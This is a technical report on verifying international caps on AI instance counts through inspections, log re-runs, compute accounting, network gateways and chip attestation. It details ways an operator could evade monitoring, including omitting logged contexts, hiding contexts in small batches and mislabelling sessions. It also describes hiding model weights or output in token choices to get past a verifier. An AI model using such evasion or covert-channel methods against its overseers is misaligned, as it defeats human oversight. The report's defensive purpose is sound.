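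Small errors in declared computing power can also become larger errors in the number of instances. Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing could limit the error in a company's disclosure to about 6%, even if the company had strong reasons to cheat. In their example, the company uses 21% of its computing power to serve customers. If it secretly used another 6% for the same purpose, it would be running almost 30% more of those instances than it declared.

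### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

The personnel layers need no new hardware, so states could set them up quickly. They work because large projects involve many people, any of whom may reveal what they know.

Baker and colleagues outline whistleblower programmes in which employees could confidentially read some of the claims their employer had made to the verifier. An engineer who runs the serving software could then notice that the declared peak was half the number on the company's own monitoring screen. Employees would also regularly meet the verifier's staff in person, which would make it harder for the employer to silence them. The programmes could accept anonymous reports and pay rewards.

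Scher and colleagues' draft adds legal protection for employees, contractors, suppliers and officials, and for family members who are at risk. It bans retaliation, voids non-disclosure agreements that would block a report, and obliges states to offer asylum. It leaves out payments, which could improve the flow of information but might look like bribing citizens to betray their country.

Interviews can expose a violation that nobody meant to reveal. If inspectors separately ask several technicians how many racks serve a model and how busy they are, the answers should agree with one another and with the declaration. The two sides would agree on a narrow list of topics beforehand to protect secrets. Interviews fail if the staff can lie consistently. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. Scher and colleagues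 would let the home state oversee interviews with researchers to prevent misconduct, but an official in the room could discourage frank answers.

National intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept communications and break into computer systems without the prover's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies. Baker and colleagues suggest that states with weaker agencies could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States. But the evidence is hard for others to check, since an agency may refuse to reveal its sources and methods.

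All three methods are weaker when fewer people need to know about the violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Those people developed the models, though, and running extra copies of a finished model takes far fewer. A hidden data centre requires builders, electricians and chip suppliers, whereas running 500 contexts on a rack declared to run 100 may require only a changed settings file and someone willing to falsify the report. These methods are therefore better suited to finding hidden sites than to catching a false count at a known one.

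Automation will further reduce the number of potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as managers, maintenance staff and overseers of AI systems. They also raise the possibility of training AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A prover could remove that training, but the people who removed it could become whistleblowers.

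### What inspectors may see, and when

Inspectors can begin with the declared inventory of chips. Avellar and Grunewald would have them compare it with the serial numbers on a random sample of chips. A fairly small sample is enough to find widespread fraud. If 1% of the chips at a large site are fake or missing, checking 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. American law already requires some foreign data centres, known as Data Center Validated End Users, to keep inventory logs and file reports every six months.

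A matching serial number doesn't prove a chip is real. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men linked to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers in place of equipment that had already left. One defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone present and testing that the machines work.

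The timing of an inspection matters more for instances than for chips. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the governing council's call for an inspection, and officials may search vehicles that leave in the meantime. Those searches could stop someone from driving chips away, but not from shutting down 50,000 instances in a few seconds. Inspectors would need to be on site already or have records that the operator could not alter after the call. The draft provides for continuous verification at declared sites, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that physical inspections are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

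Under the draft treaty, inspecting a suspected site, known as a challenge inspection, also requires consensus in the council. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The treaty limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each state's territory.

A June 2026 proposal from the Alva Myrdal Centre, an arms-control research centre at Uppsala University, would take the decision to inspect away from governments. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, drew on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. They argue that states don't invoke challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator, so verification can't depend on one state being willing to accuse another. In their design, a permanent organisation would monitor electricity grids, chip exports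 and patterns in cloud use, and an anomaly in computing would automatically trigger an inspection.

They leave open how to set the trigger for an inspection. If 1,000 sites report every two weeks and 1% of honest reports look suspicious enough to trigger one, there would be 260 unnecessary inspections a year. A popular new product could suddenly double a company's active contexts without breaking any rule, while a cheat who knew the trigger could stay just below it. For a cap on instances, the safest triggers are probably contradictions within a declaration, such as more tokens than the declared chips could have generated, because a change in demand can't explain them.

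The organisation would also need skilled staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also expect inspection methods to need continuous revision, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

### Keeping secrets while being counted

Inspectors with enough access to count instances can usually see much more than the count. Logs contain customers' conversations, and serving software can reveal how a model works. The count itself may be secret, since a sudden rise at a military site could alert a rival to an operation. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

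The objection applies more to records of use than to lists of chips. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A list of data centres is not much use to a competitor, but counting instances requires records of use, which could contain the model weights.

Their main reply is the trusted cluster, a small set of computers that prover and verifier both accept as secure. Both sides would inspect the hardware and read the program that will run on it. The prover would submit encrypted logs, and the program would count the active contexts in each hour. The cluster would report only whether any hour exceeded the quota. With a report every two weeks, the verifier would receive 26 yes-or-no answers a year, without learning the actual counts or reading any conversations.

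A trusted cluster can process only what the prover sends it, so logs that omit 400 contexts would pass its checks. The verifier also needs a way to check that the logs are accurate and account for all the work the chips did. Harack and colleagues therefore propose combining a jointly verified data centre with special monitoring hardware in the prover's own data centres. In July 2025 they judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but could do so after five years of serious effort.

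AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that there is no need to wait, and proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to internal logs and measurements of computing use. This would expose trade secrets, but the article argues that they leak anyway, because employees change jobs and publish research, and states can bribe insiders or hack the companies. Inspections like these would be the most direct way available to count instances, since the inspectors would see the same figures as the company's engineers.

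The argument is less convincing for military and intelligence data centres, where states have more to lose and guard their secrets more closely. Scher and colleagues would give foreign inspectors less physical access to these sites and rely more on automated monitoring, which is the kind of verification that needs the most development.

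## Metering inference from logs and re-run samples

A company's logs list the requests its models answered, so anyone who trusts the logs can count instances from them. A verifier who doesn't trust them can repeat a random sample of the logged work on another computer and compare the results. This shows whether the entries are true, but the verifier needs other evidence to find out if any are missing, such as how long the chips ran and what data left the building.

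### From a request to an audit

For each request, the prover's server records the input text, the output text, the version of the model and software, and the seed, a number that fixes the random choices a model makes while writing. The server then computes the record's hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the record. It can reduce a whole day's log to one string by combining the hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. The prover sends only that string to the verifier, who can't read any conversations from it.

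Once the verifier has the string, the prover can no longer change the log unnoticed. The verifier then picks records at random, because a prover that could predict the picks could keep those records accurate and falsify the rest. For each record picked, the prover submits the record to a trusted cluster along with some of the other hashes (20 are enough for a million records), which prove that the record was in the log from the start. The cluster re-runs the model on the recorded input and reports whether the output matches. In Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the audit takes place inside the prover's facility, and the verifier receives only a result in an agreed format.

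*Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that storing the logs would add about 0.01% to the cost of inference. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, since some AI companies let customers choose to have none of their data kept. The prover could delete logs after a few days, or large customers could keep their own, but a verifier who received a tip a month later might then have nothing to check.

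Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe a similar procedure for a company that fears an intruder in its own servers. They assume the intruder can't alter the log. Under a treaty, the party under suspicion writes the log, so the verifier needs an independent way to tell whether it is complete.

### How many chip-hours the declared work explains

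One such check is compute accounting, which compares the computation that the hardware could have done with the computation that declared work explains. A chip-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour. Baker and colleagues give this formula:

Chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. If the estimated chip-hours for the declared work are close to the chip-hours that the prover's accelerators were active, the accelerators had little time left for undeclared work.

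Suppose a firm has 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them all day, for a total of 24,000 chip-hours. It declares that its model read and wrote 43 billion tokens. If the model needs 200 billion operations per token, that makes about 8.6 × 10²¹ operations. The number of chip-hours they explain depends on the utilisation:

| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained |
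|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24,000 | 0 |
| 20% | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 30% | 8,000 | 16,000 |

If the verifier assumes 10% but the firm achieves 30%, the firm can finish its declared work in a third of the time and use the other 16,000 chip-hours to run twice as many undeclared instances as it declared. An honest firm that achieves 10% when the verifier assumes 30% will look as if it is hiding two thirds of its work.

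Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. They propose that the verifier assume a high but achievable utilisation rate and help honest provers reach it, perhaps with compensation. This is harder for inference than for training, because an operator may have good reasons to accept low utilisation. Small batches give users faster answers but leave much of the chips' arithmetic capacity idle.

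Extra instances are also easiest to hide in those small batches. By Epoch AI's formula, a rack needs only about 6% more time to write 1,000 tokens for each of 100 users than for one. A prover could declare a single fast context and run 99 others in the same batch, and the verifier could not tell from chip-hours alone whether the rack had served one context or 100.

The prover can also make the declared work look larger than it was. Baker and colleagues mention claiming the same job more than once and submitting code with calculations that never ran. The verifier can search for duplicates and inspect the code, but Baker and colleagues expect padded code to be harder to catch than duplicates.

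### What a random sample can catch

The chance that a sample contains at least one false record depends on the share of records that are false, *p*, and the number of records checked, *k*:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If 1% of logged requests are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.1% are false, the chance is about 26%.

| Share of records that are false | 300 checks | 3,200 checks | 32,000 checks |
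|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 27% | 96% |

As long as the log is much longer than the sample, checking a company with a billion requests takes no more work than checking one with a million. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, calculates that re-running 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each would take about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for one day's traffic on OpenRouter. Checking agents' requests takes more computation because their contexts are longer. At 100,000 tokens per request, the same number of checks would need about 17 times as much.

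Repeated rounds also make detection more likely. A prover who falsifies 0.1% of its records has a 74% chance of passing one round of 300 checks, but only a 5% chance of passing ten. Cankaya's working paper relies on this. It assumes a covert adversary, meaning a state that will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden, and argues that such a state is deterred when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain.

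These probabilities apply only to what the prover logged. If a company leaves 400 contexts out of its log, the verifier could re-run every record without finding a discrepancy. Omission is the obvious way to cheat on an instance cap, because the prover wants the total to look smaller and has no need to lie about the instances it declares.

### Why a second run gives different text

A re-run may not exactly match even an accurate record, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. A computer that kept three significant digits would add 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right and get 1,000, because it would round away each 4. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,010. Accelerators do huge numbers of such sums in parallel, and the software often changes the order when the batch size changes.

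The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model writes next when two candidates have almost equal scores. All the text after that token can then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of a large open model on the same input, with random choices turned off, produced 80 different outputs.

DiFR, short for divergence from reference, measures how far the prover's output is from what a trusted copy of the model would have written. In the first version, Token-DiFR, the verifier uses the recorded seed to reproduce the model's random choices. A common way of choosing the next token is to give every candidate a score, add random noise to each score, and write the token with the highest total. With the same seed, the verifier gets the same noise and can calculate:

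Divergence = total for the verifier's preferred token − total for the token the prover logged

Both totals come from the verifier's own run. If the two tokens are the same, the divergence is zero. If rounding changed the choice between two nearly tied tokens, the divergence is small. A different model or altered settings will produce larger or more frequent divergences. The verifier averages over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs. It processes the logged text all at once instead of generating it again, so an early mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons. This is also three to five times faster than generating the text.

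Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million output tokens per configuration. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between prover and verifier. To simulate cheating, they quantised the models, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes a model cheaper to run. Token-DiFR detected this within 300 output tokens with an AUC above 0.999, a measure of how well a test separates two groups, where 1 is perfect.

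Storing the KV cache in 8 bits instead of 16 is a subtler change, and it usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. This change matters more for counting instances because it halves the memory each one needs. The server with room for 125 caches of 5 GB could then hold about 250.

The second version, Activation-DiFR, needs far fewer tokens but requires changes to the prover's software. While the model generates text, the server saves a compressed fingerprint of its activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers that the model calculates for each token. The verifier recomputes the fingerprint and measures the distance between the two. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with the same accuracy from 2 output tokens, because quantisation changes the activations even when the chosen token stays the same. It needed up to 20 tokens to detect the compressed cache in the hardest tests.

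A prover could get past Activation-DiFR by producing text some other way, then running it through the declared model and saving valid fingerprints. Token-DiFR closes this gap, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both where the stakes are high.

Both versions require the prover to load the model's weights into the trusted cluster. The tests did not cover speculative decoding, so an inspectorate would need a tested method for operators who use it. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs of the 30-billion-weight model from two types of chip, the basic Token-DiFR score could no longer reliably detect the smallest changes.

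A mismatch doesn't prove bad intent. Some companies serving Kimi K2 reached only 61% to 72% similarity with a reference version on a rough measure of how the model used tools, and a bug in Anthropic's inference service went unnoticed for weeks. Cankaya warns in a working paper that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation, but that a prover who could blame any anomaly on a malfunction would have little to fear. The parties would need to agree in advance on how to investigate a failed check and decide whether error or malice caused it.

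### Watching what leaves the building

A prover that runs undeclared instances usually wants to use their output, which has to leave the data centre. A verifier who can account for all outgoing data can therefore catch some of the work missing from the log.

Rinberg and colleagues studied a closely related problem, in which an attacker who controls an inference server smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. The attacker can encode the weights by choosing between plausible next tokens according to a secret code. But when a verifier knows the seed, the model should usually have produced one particular token, so the attacker can use only the few positions where rounding might have changed the choice. On the 30-billion-weight model, this cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the maximum. Stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes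 of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 1% in its abstract but 0.01% in its text. The difference matters to an inspectorate because 10,000 honest items would produce up to 100 false alarms at the first rate and about one at the second.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A gateway containing network taps would sit on the cables between the cluster and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, who could later demand the data behind any hash. If 400 undeclared contexts answered outside customers, the hashed traffic would include their answers, and the prover would have no logged work to explain them.

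The gateway also removes places to hide a message by overwriting arbitrary numbers in packet headers and sending packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries less information. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because passive optical splitters copy the light in a fibre. The prover can use the copy to confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can use it to confirm that nobody has altered them.

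Some hidden output could still get through. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 accelerators, each writing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak about 40 million bits per second through its choice of tokens. This estimate assumes that the prover controls every answer and that the verifier's re-runs must allow for rounding differences. A token carries at most about 17 bits, so the leak could carry the full output of roughly 67,000 hidden instances, each writing 35 tokens per second. That is about 0.6% of the 11 million instances that the declared traffic could represent, but it might exceed a small quota.

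An agent that works all day and delivers a single page uses very little of the channel, and one that trains or tests other models inside the same data centre may send out nothing. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the gateway doesn't directly prevent hidden work inside the cluster. It also depends on guards and sensors to ensure that data has no other way out. Nobody has yet built the full device, although Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

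Taps on the links between accelerators would reveal more about what a cluster is doing, but Baker and colleagues calculate that one tap could fill a 1-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds. Nobody yet knows how to reconstruct from these data which program the cluster ran and whether it ran anything else. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, writes that engineers still don't know whether the light signal would need amplifying after a splitter, and recommends starting with a demonstration on inference alone.

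### The cost of exact replay

Verification would be simpler if every re-run gave exactly the same result. Software can enforce this by always adding numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. *EigenAI* (2026) proposes a commercial service in which operators issue receipts for deterministic inference and re-run the work if someone challenges it.

One objection to enforced determinism is that it slows down all inference to check a small sample. An early version by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, reduced output by about 20%. At that rate, a firm under a cap on instances would lose about a fifth of its output on monitored chips. This would give it a reason to move work to unmonitored chips, and the firms that complied would lose the most output.

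Cankaya's paper on bit-exact verification offers the best reply so far. It shows that ordinary inference software usually gives identical results anyway, provided that the second run uses the same type of chip, weights, software versions, division of work between chips, and batch size. All of these except batch size normally stay fixed while a model is running. The prover therefore has to record only one extra number each time the hardware runs the model, and nothing slows down. (If the software processes new requests and continuing ones together, it must also log which are which and how long they are.)

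Cankaya tested this on unmodified software with several families of open models and found exact matches in nearly every case. The exceptions came from software for certain compressed models that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and predicts every rounding step of four types of NVIDIA chip, so the verifier might not need the prover's hardware. The program reproduced a 4-billion-weight model exactly. It does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most frontier models.

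DeepSeek's engineers took a different approach. According to Cankaya, the technical report on DeepSeek V4 describes deterministic software that adds little overhead and whose results don't depend on batch size. Between them, the two approaches largely answer the objection about speed, but only the first leaves evidence of how many contexts ran together, which matters for counting instances.

In Cankaya's tests, adding other contexts to a batch usually changed the rounding errors in the original context, regardless of what the added contexts contained. So if a prover logs a batch of 100 but ran 500, a re-run with 100 should give slightly different internal numbers. The output text would often be the same, so the prover would have to commit to a hash of the internal numbers along with each record.

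The signal cannot always distinguish batch sizes. Neighbouring sizes, such as 4 and 5, sometimes gave identical results during decoding, although this became rarer as contexts grew longer. During prefill, batch size had no effect on the results for texts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Software like DeepSeek's removes the signal entirely. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require provers to use software that leaves such traces, and a treaty on instance numbers would have good reason to include that requirement.

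The prover could still run hidden contexts in a batch of their own, but that takes much more time. By Epoch AI's formula, a rack running 100 contexts in one batch needs 0.92 seconds to write 1,000 tokens in every context. Two batches of 50, run one after the other, need 0.89 seconds each, or 1.78 seconds in total. Checking batch sizes would therefore force the prover to use extra chip-hours for hidden instances, which compute accounting can look for. It would also make the accounting more precise, because the verifier could time a batch of the declared size on a trusted cluster with the same chips instead of guessing at utilisation.

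### Proofs without a second run

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to re-run inference. The prover would attach a mathematical proof to each output, showing that a particular model produced that output from a particular input. The verifier could check the proof without seeing the weights or the text.

The difficulty is that these proofs are slow to generate. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds to prove one token from a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, proving the 35 tokens that a single instance writes in one second would take about 26 hours. Cankaya's working paper therefore treats these proofs as a later replacement for re-running samples.

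*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method with a weaker guarantee. The prover commits to the model's activations, and the verifier asks it to open selected parts and checks them without running the model. For LLaMA2, an older open model, this added 0.97% to the prover's inference time, and verification took 0.12% of inference time. The verifier checks only some layers, so it could miss a change in the others. Baser and colleagues also note that the commitment checks alone don't establish where the committed values came from.

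A correct output doesn't show how much computation produced it. A prover might declare a hollow model, one that looks large but whose outputs a much smaller calculation can predict. It could then report the chip-hours the large model would need and use the difference to run undeclared instances. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the prover to reproduce the model's activations as well as its outputs, which would make this harder.

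### From tokens to contexts

Even if the verifier is satisfied that every logged token is genuine and none is missing, it still has to work out how many instances wrote them. Logs usually group requests into sessions, but the prover assigns the session labels. If the prover puts ten agents under one label, the count falls from ten to one, and every token still passes the re-run.

A program in the trusted cluster could check the labels against the text of the requests. An agent sends its growing context back to the model at every step, so the program could link each request to the earlier one whose text it continues. Ten agents under one label would then appear as ten separate threads. The prover can't easily invent a shared history for them, because a re-run with the wrong context would give different tokens.

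To use this method, the treaty would have to specify when a summary continues an old instance and when contexts with the same beginning count as separate instances. Agents often replace a long context with a summary, which breaks its continuity. Thousands of unrelated agents may start from the same instructions, and an agent that copies itself shares its whole history with the copy up to that moment.

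Timing gives a minimum count that doesn't depend on the threads. A model writes only one token at a time in each context, so two outputs being written at the same time must come from different contexts. Since both sides can record when each hash leaves the gateway, the verifier could count how many answers were in progress at once, at least among those streamed to outside users.

In ordinary decoding, each pass through the model adds one token to every context in the batch, so dividing tokens by passes gives a more direct count of active contexts, without using session labels. The company with one replica writes 3,500 tokens per second in 35 passes, which gives 100 contexts. If speculative decoding produced three tokens per context in each pass, the same figures would mean only about 33 contexts.

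Cankaya's working paper proposes capturing enough evidence to identify every pass and match it to the hardware and time at which it ran. The verifier could then add up the batch sizes on all replicas at any moment to get the number of active contexts. If a limit counts every context active within the past hour, the verifier would also need the text threads to distinguish ten agents taking turns from one agent working continuously. Both methods would count a single context given ten jobs one after another as one instance, which is correct.

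## Attestation built into AI chips

Logs and re-runs depend on records that the prover's own computers produce. An AI chip could sign some of those records as it works, so that the verifier could tell if anyone had altered them. An attestation is a chip's signed statement about its identity and the software it is running. Cloud companies already use attestation to reassure customers who run confidential work on rented machines. Under a treaty, though, the chip's user may be the one cheating. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that chip security has mostly aimed to protect users rather than guard against them.

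### From a secret key to a signed report

NVIDIA publishes little about how attestation works inside its chips. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process on an H100 by intercepting messages between the chip and its software and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents. It runs as follows:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip, where only one small security processor can read it. NVIDIA also signs a certificate stating that this key belongs to a genuine chip.
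2. When the chip starts, it admits only firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) that carries NVIDIA's signature. Each piece of firmware checks the next one before letting it run. This is secure boot.
3. The chip measures the firmware by computing its hash. It mixes measurements with the burned-in secret to derive a second key, which it uses to sign reports.
4. The chip sends the verifier a signed report containing 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. The verifier checks the certificates, asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them is no longer valid, and compares the measurements with approved values from another NVIDIA service.
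5. If everything matches, the chip can begin work under confidential computing, which encrypts data on its way in and out and stops the machine's owner from reading the chip's memory.

To test the last step, Gu and colleagues tried to read every control address that the chip exposes to its host computer. With the protection on, only 0.02% of the addresses returned a value other than zero, but that was 1,042 addresses with no public explanation. Some of the information that accompanies commands to the chip was also unencrypted. An owner could use it to follow what the chip was doing, and perhaps to repeat or drop commands.

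The accelerator's attestation report covers its own firmware, not the program that serves the model. That program starts on the server's CPU, which needs its own confidential computing and makes its own measurements. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the company EQTY Lab links the two chips' attestations. Keys from both chips sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and another key signs any code or data loaded later.

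| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Burned-in key, secure boot, signed report | Present in the H100 |
| Encrypted traffic between processor and accelerator | Present in the H100 |
| The same protection across several accelerators | Unavailable on the H100 server that Gu and colleagues tested; NVIDIA has suggested it for later chips |
| Usage meters that the owner cannot reset | Proposed; O'Gara and colleagues note that users can reset today's counters |
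| Licences that expire | Proposed for AI chips; Intel already sells licences that unlock some chip functions |
| A separate processor that checks rules, inside a tamper-proof enclosure | Proposed |

The third row is important for counting instances because attestation that works on only one chip at a time can't cover a full replica of a model that needs several chips. The weights of Kimi K2.6, for example, take up 500 GB and an H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a single replica needs at least seven H100s.

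### What a signed count would contain

A valid signature shows which software started on which chip, but not how many contexts that software is serving, because the same program, with the same hash, can serve one context or 500. If the program has a setting for the maximum number of contexts, the hardware could measure that setting too, and the signature would then be evidence of an upper limit. An actual count requires the program itself to track its sessions and report them.

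The verifier would first read the program's source code, build the program from it and record the hash. An attestation with the same hash would show that the prover had started the audited program and not an altered copy. Suppose the company with one replica and 100 active contexts runs it on eight accelerators, at 35 tokens per second for each context. Its report for one hour might look like this:

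| Entry | Example | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Random number chosen by the verifier | A new one for each report | The signature, which shows that the report isn't an old one |
| Chips | Eight identities | The burned-in keys |
| Firmware | Hashes from each chip | Secure boot and measurement |
| Serving program | One hash | The ordinary processor's measurement |
| Model | Hash of the weights | The record of data loaded later |
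| Period and report number | Noon to 1 pm, report 412 | A secure clock and a counter that can only rise |
| Peak active contexts | 100 | The audited program |
| Tokens written | 12.6 million | The audited program |
| Decoding passes | 126,000 | The audited program |

Only the last three entries matter for a cap, and the hardware can't verify any of them. If a flaw makes the program miss half the contexts, the chips will still produce a valid signature for the wrong number. Dividing tokens by passes gives 100, which agrees with the declared peak, but all three figures come from the same program. The verifier could check them separately by re-running a sample of the logged work at the declared batch sizes.

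All eight chips also work on the same 100 contexts, so a verifier who added up the counts from each chip would get 800. Petrie and Aarne deal with a similar problem in their method for counting the operations that went into a trained model. Each accelerator has its own identifier and keeps a separate tally for every other accelerator that contributed. To count instances, the report would have to identify the replica as well as the chips.

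Auditing the program once isn't enough, because operators update their serving software often. An operator with an urgent security hole to fix can't wait for two governments to read the new version. Auditors could have less to check under one of Petrie and Aarne's options, which gives developers access to the hardware only through a framework with a limited set of functions. If one function opened every context and added it to the count, auditors could concentrate on that function and the code protecting it. The framework would also have to stop developers from packing several simultaneous conversations into what looks like one context.

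Attestation also has a more basic gap. Petrie and Aarne note that it makes records harder to falsify but doesn't prevent the owner from running other software. The company could run the audited program for 20 hours a day and something else for the other four. Because the reports are numbered and timestamped, the verifier would see that four hours were missing, but not whether the chips were idle or serving 500 contexts during that time.

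### Certificates for whole data centres

O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that would certify the size of a workload or how many hours they had been active. This goes further than reporting which software started. If chips could securely meter their own work, compute accounting would no longer depend on guessing utilisation.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls such records receipts and proposes combining them. A thousand servers could each sign an hourly count, and a protected program could add the counts and sign a single statement that the total never exceeded 100,000. The verifier would not learn the count at any one site. Idle chips could provide receipts too, which would fill the four-hour gap in the example if the chips had been idle.

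*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that features built into chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of its six verification layers. It also suggests they might work for small-scale use of a model, where power measurements are too imprecise and too few people are involved for whistleblowers to be reliable. That would help verify a cap on instances, because a site too small to matter under a training agreement can still run thousands of agents.

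According to the same source, researchers still need a way to establish what a workload does even if the prover has written its code to disguise it. They also need open, thoroughly tested designs for secure boot and confidential computing, which leading chipmakers would then have to adopt.

### Licences that expire

A licence could give the owner a reason not to switch to other software. In the system O'Gara and colleagues describe, a licence is a signed file that allows one chip to do a fixed amount of computation. A meter on the chip tracks how much computation the chip has done, for example in clock cycles. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it gets another. The owner can't forge a licence without the issuer's key. Each licence also identifies its chip and has a serial number, and the chip rejects any licence whose number isn't higher than that of the last one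 it accepted.

A limit on clock cycles would not directly cap the number of instances, because the operator can run more of them at a lower speed. The licence would be more useful for enforcing reporting. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the issuer could renew licences only after auditors had received evidence that the chips were following the rules. A server with four unexplained hours would then stop working when its current licence expired. If licences lasted two weeks, however, it might run undeclared instances for most of that time first.

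Whoever issues the licences can also shut down someone else's data centres. Petrie and colleagues discuss requiring signatures from a majority of a group of states, or accepting a licence from any one of several. They also propose a baseline of activities that a chip could always perform without a licence, such as running a model that the authorities had approved as safe. Most chips used for inference might then never need a licence. That is sensible if the danger lies in training new models, but it would defeat a cap on instances, which is meant to stop an actor from running more copies of an approved model.

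### A second processor to watch the first

The most ambitious proposal is Petrie and colleagues' flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It would put each accelerator, or a small group of them, in a secure enclosure with a small chip called a guarantee processor. This chip could see the data and instructions going in and out, and it could sign certificates or, if the parties agreed, block work that broke a rule. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the accelerator.

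The main attraction for counting is that the guarantee processor might not have to rely on the serving program. In one version of Petrie and Aarne's proposal, developers would declare each operation, including the dimensions of its matrices, and the guarantee processor would recompute random portions to check that the accelerator had done what they declared. In ordinary decoding, every active context adds one row to the matrix that the model processes in each pass, so a guarantee processor that knew the dimensions could count the contexts. Speculative decoding and new requests in the same batch would also add rows, so the rule for converting rows into contexts would have to account for both.

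Enforcing a cap would also need much less storage than keeping a complete record. Petrie and Aarne estimate that describing every operation might take 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator, or 1 gigabyte per second for a cluster of 100,000. For a cap, each guarantee processor would need to store little more than its highest count for each short interval.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the design to all leading chips would take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips would stay useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total wait of 3.7 to 7.9 years. The wait would probably be longer for a cap on instances, because a chip too old to train a leading model can still run one.

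A faster option is to add the guarantee processor to existing machines, for instance by replacing the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. This needs less help from the chipmaker, but the added part may be easier for an attacker to disconnect. It would also be able to monitor only the data passing through it, unless it could read the accelerator's memory directly.

### Probes that need no trusted chip

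In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how busy a GPU is without trusting the GPU or the computer that contains it. The verifier sends a problem that the GPU can solve quickly only if it has resources to spare, then times the answer.

Their most useful probe for this purpose tests memory. The verifier fills part of the GPU's fast memory with random data, which the owner can't compress. At unpredictable moments, the verifier sends a new random number and asks for a hash that depends on both the number and the stored data. If the owner has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection, which delays the answer.

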